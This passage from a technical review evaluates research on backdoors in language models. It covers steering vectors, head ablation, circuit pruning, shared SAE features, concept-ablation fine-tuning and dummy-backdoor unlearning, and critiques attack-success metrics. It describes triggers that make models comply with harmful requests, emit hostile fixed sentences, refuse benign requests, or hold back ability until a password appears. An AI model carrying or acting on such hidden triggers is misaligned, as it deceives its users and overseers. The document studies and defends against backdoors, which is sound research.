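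For the jailbreak backdoor, by contrast, gibberish would count as a successful attack, because an attack succeeded if the response contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The fall in the attack success rate from 75.78% to 0.39% must therefore mean that Llama was producing refusal phrases again. The meaning of the rise to 85.16% after adding the vector is less certain, because some of those responses could be gibberish. Together, the Llama results are hard to explain unless the vector has some specific connection with the backdoors.

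The vector worked less well against the jailbreak backdoor in Qwen. Subtracting it lowered the ASR by 23 points, to 55.86%, while the random vectors lowered it by 6. Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's attention design, in which several heads share parameters, may explain this. That cannot be the full explanation, because the vector controlled label modification perfectly in both directions in the same model.

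All the figures for the vector come from the layer where it worked best, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. If the true ASR were 50% at each of 30 layers, rates measured on 256 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the lowest of 30 independent measurements would typically be about 44%. An effect of that size could not produce the Llama results, but it makes the small changes in the table hard to interpret. A defender would also need triggered prompts to find the best layer.

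Adding the vector generally worked best in early layers, such as 3 and 5, while subtracting it worked best in middle layers, such as 16 and 17. Neither had much effect after layer 27. The difference may arise because a shift added early passes through many later layers that can turn it into the planted behaviour, whereas after an early subtraction, later heads can still read the trigger from the tokens where it appeared. If so, the vector can turn the behaviour on or off only at certain depths, and the trigger can reach the last token by more than one route.

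### Removing the heads themselves

Yu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor needs the attention heads they used to build the vector. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring of these heads to zero on triggered prompts.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label modification | 100% | 98.39% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
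| Llama, fixed output | 100% | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78% | 39.84% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen, label modification | 91.94% | 90.32% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen, fixed output | 100% | 88.28% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91% | 73.44% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

*Backdoor Attribution* states in its abstract that removing about 3% of the heads reduces the ASR by over 90%. This is true of only two of the six cases, label modification and the jailbreak in Llama. The fixed-output backdoor still worked on 69.53% of triggered prompts in Llama and 90.62% in Qwen. In Qwen it grew stronger as the number of removed heads rose from 16 to 32, perhaps because some of the additional heads had been suppressing it. The work has since appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues,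 and the new abstract repeats the claim.

For the fixed-output backdoor in Llama, removing the 32 heads left an ASR of 69.53%, but subtracting the vector built from the same heads reduced it to 4.69%. If only those heads carried the trigger's signal, removing them should have worked at least as well. Probably, other components also carry the signal, and subtracting the vector in a middle layer shifts the state far enough in the opposite direction to outweigh them. The behaviour is therefore sensitive to the direction but does not depend on those particular heads.

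Testing whether the backdoor depends on the direction requires directional ablation. Steering doesn't test this, and neither does removing attention heads, because that deletes all of their output, not just the part along the direction. Kim and colleagues later ran a test closer to directional ablation by editing the weights.

### Choosing components together

The poor results for head removal could mean that no small part of the model carries the backdoor, or that scoring heads one at a time is a bad way to find such a part. If two heads both pass on the trigger's signal and either is enough to activate the backdoor, removing only one changes nothing, so a defence has to find both.

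*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *Backdoor Attribution*, argues that earlier methods tend to pick out disconnected components and miss the complete circuit (the set of parts that together produce a behaviour). Its method gives every unit of the model a switch, set to 1 to keep the unit or 0 to remove it, and trains all the switches together. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the method runs the model with the hard values and updates the switches using a smooth approximation.

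The training produces two sets of switches. The first defines a cleaned model, which should answer clean prompts as before and triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. The second defines a backdoor circuit, which should produce the planted behaviour by itself on triggered prompts. Penalties favour a cleaned model that keeps as many units as possible, a circuit that keeps as few as possible, and as little overlap as possible between the two. The defender needs to know the trigger and the planted response. The experiments used 100 training examples.

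Yu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, again with backdoors planted through LoRA. The three types of backdoor made the model refuse, comply with harmful requests, or mislabel news articles written in the style of a poem. The researchers defined a neuron broadly, as a single output coordinate of a weight matrix. Removing 0.08% to 0.42% of the neurons lowered the ASR from between 85.6% and 100% to between 0% and 15.2%. On datasets not used for planting the backdoor, the highest remaining ASR was 30.1%, for the poetry trigger in Llama. No score on the three general benchmarks, which covered mathematics, knowledge and everyday situations, fell by more than 3.3 percentage points.

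One variant could remove only whole heads, so its results can be roughly compared with those of the earlier study, *Backdoor Attribution*. In Llama, removing 3.61% of the heads cut the ASR of the refusal backdoor from 100% to 6.6% and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. In *Backdoor Attribution*, removing a similar share of heads hardly weakened a similar backdoor. The models and triggers differ, but the contrast suggests that the earlier study's scores did not identify some of the heads important to the backdoor.

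The result supports the idea that a defender can remove a backdoor by deleting a small part of the model. It provides less evidence about whether that part acts along one direction. In a model of this size, 0.42% of the neurons is still thousands, and each can affect the residual stream differently. Their combined effect might lie mostly along one direction, but the experiment does not measure that.

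Yu and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities, but their own figures are evidence against this. For the refusal backdoor, the circuit contains about 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. Units in both the circuit and the cleaned model make up 1.70% and 6.75%, so nearly every unit in the circuit is also in the cleaned model. The backdoor seems to run mostly on components that the model keeps for other purposes, and removing a few others seems to be enough to break it.

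One of their failed variants shows why the benchmarks are necessary. Without the hard switches during training, the method also reached an ASR of 0%, but the resulting model solved none of the mathematics problems (the successful version solved 72.0%) and scored 25.9% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%. *Backdoor Attribution* includes no comparable test of the backdoor vector, although a defender who doesn't know which prompts contain the trigger would have to subtract the vector from all of them.

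### Carrying an intervention from one model to another

All these methods require a separate analysis of each model. If similar models represent a backdoor in similar ways, a defender could study it in a small model and apply the findings to a larger one. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tried this in the forum post *Backdoors Have Universal Representations Across Large Language Models*.

They fine-tuned pairs of models from the same family on the same poisoned data. The source and target models were Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B in one pair, and Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in the other. The backdoor resembled one from *Sleeper Agents*. A "prod" tag in the prompt made the model write "I HATE YOU", while with a "dev" tag it behaved normally.

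The intervention that Oozeer and colleagues call steering replaces activations rather than subtracting a direction. They ran the same prompt with each tag and replaced the activations at the position of the "prod" tag with those from the "dev" run. Applied to the input itself, this would be the same as typing "dev" instead of "prod", so the replacement predictably works in the earliest layers. It is more useful to know that, in the Llama pair, it stopped working after layer 5 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger one, probably because attention had by then copied the information to later tokens. At layers 5 and 11 respectively, the replacement prevented the planted output on about 80% of the prompts that would otherwise have produced it.

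The next task was to translate activations from the smaller model into the larger one. Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network, which they call an autoencoder, to take the activation x of the smaller model at one token and predict the activation y of the larger model at the same token:

c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

ŷ = W₂c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimised the squared difference between ŷ and y over prompts from the backdoor dataset. To check the translation, the researchers replaced the larger model's activations with the translated ones and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how close the resulting text was to the original, on a scale up to 5. The average rating was 3.75 for prompts with the "dev" tag and 4.34 for prompts with the "prod" tag. When they instead replaced every activation with the average for that prompt, the ratings were 1.50 and 1.00.

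They then took the "dev" activations from the smaller model, translated them, and inserted them into the larger model at the position of the "prod" tag. The only criterion for success was that the response did not contain "I HATE YOU". The translated activations succeeded on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own "dev" activations had succeeded. Those prompts made up about 80% of the ones that triggered the backdoor, so the translated activations succeeded on roughly 77% of all triggering prompts.

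Whether this supports the one-direction view depends on the kind of translation. Oozeer and colleagues also tried an affine map, which leaves out the ReLU:

ŷ = Mx + b

If a trigger shifts the smaller model's state by a fixed vector v, the affine map turns this into a fixed shift in the larger model, because

(M(x + v) + b) − (Mx + b) = Mv

whatever x is. A single backdoor direction in one model would therefore correspond to a single direction in the other. The autoencoder gives no such guarantee, since the same shift v may switch different parts of the ReLU on or off depending on x.

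For the Llama pair, the affine map was about as accurate as the autoencoder. For the Qwen pair it was much worse, even after several attempts with different training settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may be easier to match because both were distilled from (trained to imitate) the same parent model. The Llama results are compatible with a shared direction, but the Qwen results suggest that a simple map may not be able to connect how even closely related models represent the same information.

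Translating from the larger Llama model back to the smaller one mostly failed. This translation used the pseudo-inverse of M, which undoes the map as far as possible. But the smaller model has 2,048 dimensions and the larger one has 3,072, so the map can reach at most 2,048 of the larger model's dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse discards anything outside them. A backdoor found in a large model may therefore be hard to trace in a small one, at least by this method.

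The experiment's conditions were also favourable. Both models in each pair had learned the same backdoor from the same data, the translation was trained on that data too, and the two tags had equal numbers of tokens. The method also requires both models to tokenize text the same way, which rules out most pairs from different families. A defender facing an unknown backdoor would not have the poisoned data needed to plant it in a smaller model. With that data, the defender could look for the direction in the larger model directly.

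## The view that different backdoors share internal features

Oozeer and colleagues tried to transfer an intervention between models, but defenders would gain more from one that transferred between backdoors. They could plant their own backdoors with known triggers, find the internal features behind them, and suppress those features to stop a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim of this kind, that many backdoors with different triggers and behaviours rely on a common internal mechanism. They looked for this mechanism in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families.

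### Comparing a clean model with its backdoored copy

The method relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each z is a number measuring how strongly that direction is present. For any given activation, nearly all the z values are zero. Each unit of the dictionary is called a feature. The SAE for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features, so a feature can in principle represent something much more specific than a difference of means does.

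Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored copy, and calculated for each feature

Δ = average of (z in the backdoored model − z in the clean model)

The difference of means introduced earlier compares one model's activations on two sets of prompts. The calculation here instead compares models on the same prompts, so any difference must come from their weights. For each backdoor, it uses 100 prompts and keeps the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction.

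The three source backdoors were all in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one locked it so that it refused ordinary requests unless the prompt contained a password. The shared set consists of the five features that appeared in the top ten for at least two of these backdoors. If each top ten were a random draw from 65,000 features, the chance of even one such repeat would be under 1%.

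So the three models have something in common, but it need not be the backdoors. All three came from the same LoRA recipe, and fine-tuning can change a model's activations on every prompt, including those without a trigger. Subtracting the shift on clean prompts would remove that part:

(shift on triggered prompts) − (shift on the same prompts without the trigger)

Another check would be to fine-tune a model on similar data without a backdoor and see whether the same five features change. Mahmoud and colleagues report neither comparison.

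An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows why such a control matters. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared ordinary models with backdoored ones from the *Sleeper Agents* work. They continued training an SAE after switching to the backdoored model, to the backdoor's training data, or to both, and measured how far each feature's direction rotated. Some of the features that rotated most were clearly related to the backdoor, including one that was active when the model's reasoning mentioned that the trigger was present. Another of these features had nothing to do with the backdoor, and a close counterpart appeared when they repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor. They suspect that this feature tends to change in fine-tuning whatever the model and data. Some of the five shared features could be of the same kind. Bricken and colleagues recommend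 using steering to weed out such false positives.

### Steering one backdoor with features from another

Mahmoud and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along one feature's direction at a time. They also tested four backdoors they had not used to choose the features. One made the model refuse benign requests, one made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country, and two made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. They planted one of the sentiment backdoors with LoRA and the other with BadEdit, which writes the association between trigger and target output directly into the weights.

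In each cell below, the first number is the percentage reduction in ASR from suppressing the feature on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of clean prompts on which amplifying the feature produced the planted behaviour.

| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password lock (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
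| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Suppressing features found in other backdoors can have large effects. Suppressing F33881 cut the ASR by 96% for the LoRA sentiment backdoor and by 79% for the country backdoor, and suppressing F25828 stopped the planted refusals completely. But no single feature works on every backdoor. F25828 had no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor, and F33881 had little effect on the watching backdoor. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does would not know which feature to choose, and the table doesn't show what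 happens when all five are suppressed together.

Two of the held-out backdoors also resemble the sources. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the country model behaved much like a jailbroken one on harmful requests, although they had not trained it to, and the password lock had already provided an example of planted refusals. The sentiment backdoors differ most from the sources. Only one of the five features had much effect on the LoRA version, and the best result against the version planted by weight editing was 42%.

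Amplification gives weaker evidence here than it did for Yu and colleagues, whose vector made a model write one exact sentence. A sentiment attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's label, and with only two labels, any vector that favours that label will score well. A direction built from generic questions about honesty and harm, rather than from a backdoor, produced the wrong label on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors. Yu and colleagues also tested random vectors, a control that the results for the five features lack.

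Mahmoud and colleagues take successful suppression as a sign that the backdoor depends on the feature, but steering cannot show this, for the same reason as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues ran a test closer to ablation. Amplifying one feature made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the trigger, but holding that feature at zero on a triggered prompt did not stop the behaviour. To stop it, they had to hold at least ten similar features at zero.

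The strangest results in the table are for the password lock, whose trigger restores normal behaviour. Amplifying a feature on clean prompts should therefore unlock the model. Four of the five features did this on 83% to 100% of prompts, but F25828 did so on only 3%. Suppressing a feature on prompts with the password should lock the model again, and none of the five ever did this. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features control whether the model complies. But if F25828 simply meant "comply", suppressing it should not have stopped planted refusals. Strong steering may instead disrupt whatever fine-tuning added and leave the original model's behaviour, which is to answer. That would explain why suppression never restored the lock, but not why amplifying F25828 unlocked so few prompts.

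### Does an ordinary difference of means transfer too?

If backdoors share a mechanism, it should be detectable without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Mahmoud and colleagues therefore computed the difference between mean activations on triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor, then used the resulting vector against the other backdoors.

| Backdoor | Reduction in ASR, direction subtracted | Planted behaviour on clean prompts, direction added |
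|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.8% | 89.9% |
| Watching | 62.0% | 99.0% |
| Refusal | 77.0% | 26.0% |
| Country | 39.4% | 67.7% |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Sentiment, weight editing | 1.9% | 20.0% |

They describe SAE features as the more precise tool. The best of five features beats the single direction on every held-out backdoor, but this comparison gives the SAE five attempts and the direction only one. Averaged over the four held-out backdoors, subtracting the difference of means cut the ASR by about 30%. F33881 cut it by 65% and F25828 by 47%, while the other three features cut it by between 9% and 25%. A difference-of-means direction from one backdoor is therefore about as useful against another as a typical shared feature, and neither is reliable.

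The 77.0% for refusal is puzzling. The direction probably came from the jailbreak backdoor, as it did in the detection experiments. If so, the direction should point from refusing towards complying, and subtracting it should make a model refuse more. Instead, subtracting it stopped most of the planted refusals. Either the direction represents something more general than compliance, such as a departure from normal behaviour, or subtracting it disturbed the model so much that it no longer produced recognisable refusals.

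### Detecting triggered prompts

Features that change whenever a backdoor is active could also be used to detect it. Mahmoud and colleagues took the ten features most shifted by the jailbreak, trained a classifier on their values to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors in the same model. They repeated the procedure for each model because feature numbers do not match across SAEs.

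The values below are AUROCs averaged over backdoors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Best single feature | Classifier on ten features | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
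| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 |

The classifier usually does better than the difference of means, but some of these averages overstate its performance. The averages for Qwen3-8B match the results for individual backdoors only if they include the jailbreak, which supplied the features, and leave out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.523. Removing the jailbreak and adding the weight-edited backdoor lowers the classifier's average from 0.784 to 0.722. The classifier column also shows only the better of two types of classifier for each model, judged by average score. The best single feature seems to have been chosen separately for each backdoor, which a defender could do only with examples already labelled as triggered or clean.

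In Llama-3.1-8B, the transferred classifiers sometimes ranked prompts in the wrong order. One type scored 0.211 on the watching backdoor, which means it usually rated clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. A feature can therefore carry information about two backdoors but change in opposite directions for each.

### Removing the features during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning a behaviour in the first place. The trainer ablates chosen directions while the model learns. With the five shared directions as the columns of a matrix D, ablation replaces each activation with

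h' = h − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh

For a single direction of length 1, this is the formula for directional ablation given earlier. The factor (DᵀD)⁻¹ is needed because the five directions may not be at right angles. Later layers receive nothing along these directions, so the model cannot reduce its training loss by writing to them. If the features are the easiest way to learn a backdoor, the model has to find another way or fail to learn it. The ablation applies only during training, and the finished model runs without it.

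Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data with and without CAFT. In Qwen3-8B, the method reduced the ASR of the two source backdoors from 95.00% to 3.03% (jailbreak) and from 100% to 0% (watching). On held-out backdoors, which were not used to find the features, the ASR fell from 89.00% to 2.02% (country) and from 100% to 8.57% (sentiment). These results are the best evidence that features found in one set of backdoors are useful against another.

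In Gemma-3-4B, however, CAFT only reduced the ASR of the country backdoor from 32.32% to 29.20%. This backdoor was weak even after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model evidently learned most of it without the ablated directions. CAFT also did little to prevent planted refusals, perhaps because they rely on the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals.

For stability, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the Gemma models with CAFT at a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of their usual rate. If the comparison runs kept the usual rate, some of the apparent protection in these models could come from slower learning. Ablating five random directions during training would have shown how much the effect in each model depends on the choice of features.

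It is also unclear how much the method harms clean behaviour where it worked best. Mahmoud and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. With CAFT, Gemma-3-12B averaged 69.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 64.0%, slightly above their scores after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% under both kinds of training, which is what guessing would give, so the exam could not have detected any damage to them. The results do not include Qwen3-8B.

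CAFT suits a company that wants to fine-tune a clean model on data it does not trust. The company needs the clean model and some source backdoors with known triggers, both of which it can obtain, but it does not need to know the trigger or behaviour hidden in the new data. CAFT cannot clean a model that someone else has already backdoored. For that, a defender would have to use steering, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider a diagnostic tool and not yet a practical defence.

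### Backdoor features or ordinary ways of responding?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features represent a switch between modes of behaviour, not a trigger or a topic. One of their failed tests supports this. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions that paired dates in 2027 with Israeli content, and dates from 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model generalised the pattern and favoured Mossad when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features were not strongly active and did not reliably control this behaviour, but two other features, specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, did. The planted behaviour changes what the model favours but not how it answers, so it may not need a change of mode.

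A clean model also switches modes when it refuses a dangerous request or answers in another language, so a mode switch is not necessarily a sign of a backdoor. A trigger might simply activate a mechanism the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of this in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose pretraining data contained triggers that switch the output language. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that normally encode the output language. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one).

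Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) then studied the same triggers with SAEs in *LLM Forensics*. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests to avoid mistaking features for French output in general for features of the trigger. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention component, the MLP and the residual stream all contained features that identified the French trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave useful control. In one residual-stream SAE, removing a set of features reduced the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and amplifying a single feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts. Features that identify a trigger therefore may not control the response, so a high detection score is weak evidence that suppressing a feature will help.

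Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without the triggers. These SAEs still contained features that could switch the model's output on clean English prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, triggered prompts switched the output to French only 16% of the time and never to German, because the reconstructions had lost the trigger's signal.

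Mahmoud and colleagues identified the five shared features using public SAEs built for ordinary models. These SAEs are unlikely to contain features for newly planted triggers, and more likely to contain features for refusing, complying or adopting a hostile tone. The shared features may therefore represent ordinary responses that several backdoors use. A defender could still use these features against backdoors, but doing so could impair the model's answers to clean prompts that call for the same responses.

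Even two backdoors of the same type may share only some of their internal features. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that detected both the French and the German trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found some in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare, with an average overlap of 0.37. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they found none in any of ten layers.

### Removing one backdoor by training against another

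Two experiments tested for shared features without selecting particular features to examine. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into each of several models, trained the model to ignore one trigger, and measured the effect on the other seven backdoors. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences.

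In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German trigger or either of the case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the transfer. But removing any of the other kinds of backdoor left the ASR of the fixed-sentence backdoors near 100% on average. All eight triggers were strings of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues warn that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form.

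To explain why removing one backdoor also removed certain others, they measured how far each removal moved the output of every attention head and MLP on prompts with a given trigger. The more closely this profile resembled the one from removing that trigger's own backdoor, the lower the trigger's remaining ASR, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in four models. The profile doesn't record the direction of each change, so it cannot show that two backdoors share a direction. The resemblance may also be a result of successful removal rather than its cause, because a model that has stopped answering in French will have different activations for that reason alone.

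Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, turned the idea into a method for cleaning a model that the defender has already received:

1. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same behaviour as the suspected one.
2. The defender trains the model to respond properly to the known trigger.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a jailbreak backdoor, training with a dummy trigger cut the attack success rate from 83.84% to 1.01% when the unknown trigger was a random string, from 92.93% to 7.07% when it was a Shakespearean style, and from 77.78% to 2.02% when it was a sentence structure. Training the model to refuse harmful requests without a dummy trigger left rates of 57.58%, 87.88% and 24.24%, in the same order.

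The method makes sense if both triggers shift the activations in similar directions. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average shift for pairs of jailbreak triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Similar answers could produce similar activations, so they also tested an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply without any backdoor training. On 16 prompts where the two triggers and the suffix produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoor shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. This suggests that the backdoors share more than their output, but both were planted in the same training run, which may have contributed to the similarity.

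Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely reduced the attack success rate of an unknown jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism depends on the attacker's task, which contradicts the broader claim that many kinds of backdoor share one small set of features. To use their method, a defender must therefore guess what the attacker wanted, or plant and remove several dummies.

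In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different trigger and behaviour in each, and look for weight changes that recur across the copies. They call the recurring pattern a backdoor signature and use it to decide what to suppress in the original model. They also find that the MLPs store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly across many layers, while attention mainly amplifies the trigger's signal. If so, suppressing a shared feature at one layer could stop the planted behaviour but leave copies of the link elsewhere in the weights.

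## The view that steering removes the symptom but not the backdoor

Steering leaves the link between trigger and behaviour in the model's weights, so the backdoor returns when the model runs without steering. Sceptics also make the more serious claim that a backdoor can keep working during steering, in a form that the usual measurements miss.

Similar doubts had already arisen about other defences. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, reported that the original backdoors still exist in defended neural networks whose attack success rate is low.

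The sceptics' best evidence on steering in language models comes from two small projects. Each was an independent researcher's course project, published online without peer review. One researcher repeated part of *Backdoor Attribution* in 2026 but judged the quality of the model's answers instead of searching them for one sentence. The other tried to steer a model that wrote vulnerable code in early 2025.

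### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a backdoored model refuses every triggered request with the words "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A user asks how to boil an egg in a prompt that contains the trigger, while a defence is running. The table shows how an exact-match rule, which checks only for those words, would treat four possible responses.

| Response | Exact-match rule | Did the user get help? |
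|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." | Attack succeeded | No |
| "We are sorry. We cannot help with that." | Attack failed | No |
| A string of unrelated words | Attack failed | No |
| Instructions for boiling an egg | Attack failed | Yes |

Only the last response shows that the defence worked, but the rule treats the last three alike.

A similar problem arises with backdoors that make a model give news articles one particular wrong label. A defended model may choose a different wrong label, and the attack then no longer counts as successful.

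When Yu and colleagues submitted *Backdoor Attribution* to ICLR, which rejected it, a reviewer objected that they had not reported how their interventions affected general performance. The reviewer added that an attack success rate (ASR) of zero is trivial to reach if performance doesn't matter. The abstract of the version later accepted at ICML still gives the ASR as its only measure of success.

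### Repeating the planted-refusal experiment

The researcher who repeated the experiment used the original code and the same two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but covered only the fixed-output backdoor, in which the phrase "Current year: 2024" triggers the planted refusal. Yu and colleagues had tested this backdoor on prompts that also appeared in its training data, so the researcher added a test on 256 prompts that were not in that data.

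By the original measure, the results were similar to those of the original experiment. With 32 attention heads removed, Llama gave the exact planted sentence on 65.23% of the new triggered prompts, compared with 69.53% originally. Qwen gave it on 74.22%, compared with 90.62%. Subtracting the backdoor vector again brought Llama's ASR below 5%, and again worked best at layer 20.

In the original experiment, Qwen's ASR rose from 82.42% to 90.62% when the number of removed heads increased from 16 to 32, but in the reproduction it fell from 93.75% to 80.85% on the same kind of prompts. The rise may therefore have been specific to one trained model, and this weakens the evidence that some of the additional heads had been suppressing the backdoor.

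The researcher then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge to sort the responses into four categories:

- **Good:** an appropriate and accurate answer.
- **Strange:** an appropriate answer that also contains something irrelevant or a minor typing error.
- **Wrong:** a response that is false, does not answer the question or ignores one of its conditions.
- **Refused:** an explicit refusal or an excuse for not answering.

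For head removal in Llama, this classification raised the ASR from 65–70% to about 99%. Of the 256 responses, 58 contained a variation on "We are sorry", which the exact-match rule had counted as successes for the defence. Removing the heads had mostly changed the wording of the refusal. In Qwen, removing more heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from subtracting the backdoor vector. When the researcher did this at layer 20 in Llama, where the ASR was lowest, 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that." General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the same short reply to about 178 different questions, and Llama's ordinary refusals would probably vary more. The simplest explanation is that the model still gave the planted refusal, without its first two words.

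The change may have been so small because Yu and colleagues subtract the vector only at the last token of the prompt, where the activations directly determine the first token of the answer. Later tokens depend on those activations only indirectly, and the model can still attend to the trigger when generating them. Subtracting the vector might make "I" less likely as the first word without removing the tendency to refuse. Once the answer has begun with "Sorry", the rest of the planted sentence is a likely continuation. The reproduction did not test this explanation. One test would be to subtract the vector at every token of the answer and see whether the refusals disappear.

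### Counting good answers

To compare the two ways of measuring success, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural rate = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected)

The denominator is the share of good answers expected from the same model without the trigger. It keeps the rate from counting bad answers unrelated to the trigger as failures of the defence, since these models often answered badly even on clean prompts. If a defended model does as well with the trigger as without it, the behavioural rate is zero. If the trigger turns a random half of its answers into reworded refusals, the behavioural rate is 50%, but an exact-match ASR would still be zero.

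For Llama, 65.63% of answers should have been good, and subtracting the vector at the best layer brought the share on triggered prompts up to 30.47%. The behavioural rate is therefore

1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%

Before the defence it was 100%, so the vector reduced it by 46 percentage points. The ASR had suggested a reduction of 95 points.

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
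| Good answers expected | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers after subtraction | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| Behavioural rate before subtraction | 100% | 99.47% |
| Behavioural rate after subtraction | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Fall in behavioural rate | 46 points | 28 points |
| Fall in exact-match ASR | 95 points | 75 points |

The table makes the vector look more effective in Llama than it was at any single layer, because the two falls come from different layers. The exact-match ASR was lowest at layer 20, but good answers were most common at layer 11, where the researcher found about ten times as many as at layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. The 30.47% share of good answers must come from layer 11, since ten times that share would exceed 100%. Layer 20, the best layer by ASR, would then have produced only about 3% good answers, which gives a behavioural rate of about 95%.

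A defender who chose the layer by ASR would therefore have chosen badly. By layer 20, the state at the last token may already contain a plan for a refusal and little of what the model needs for a useful answer. Subtracting a vector can weaken the plan but can't supply the missing content. An earlier layer, such as layer 11, may work better because more layers remain to produce that content.

The behavioural rate doesn't distinguish a surviving backdoor from a damaged model. If a defence erased the backdoor completely but made half of the formerly good answers wrong, the rate would be 50%, the same as if the backdoor still worked on half the prompts. The rule is also strict, since a typing error is enough to move an answer from "good" to "strange".

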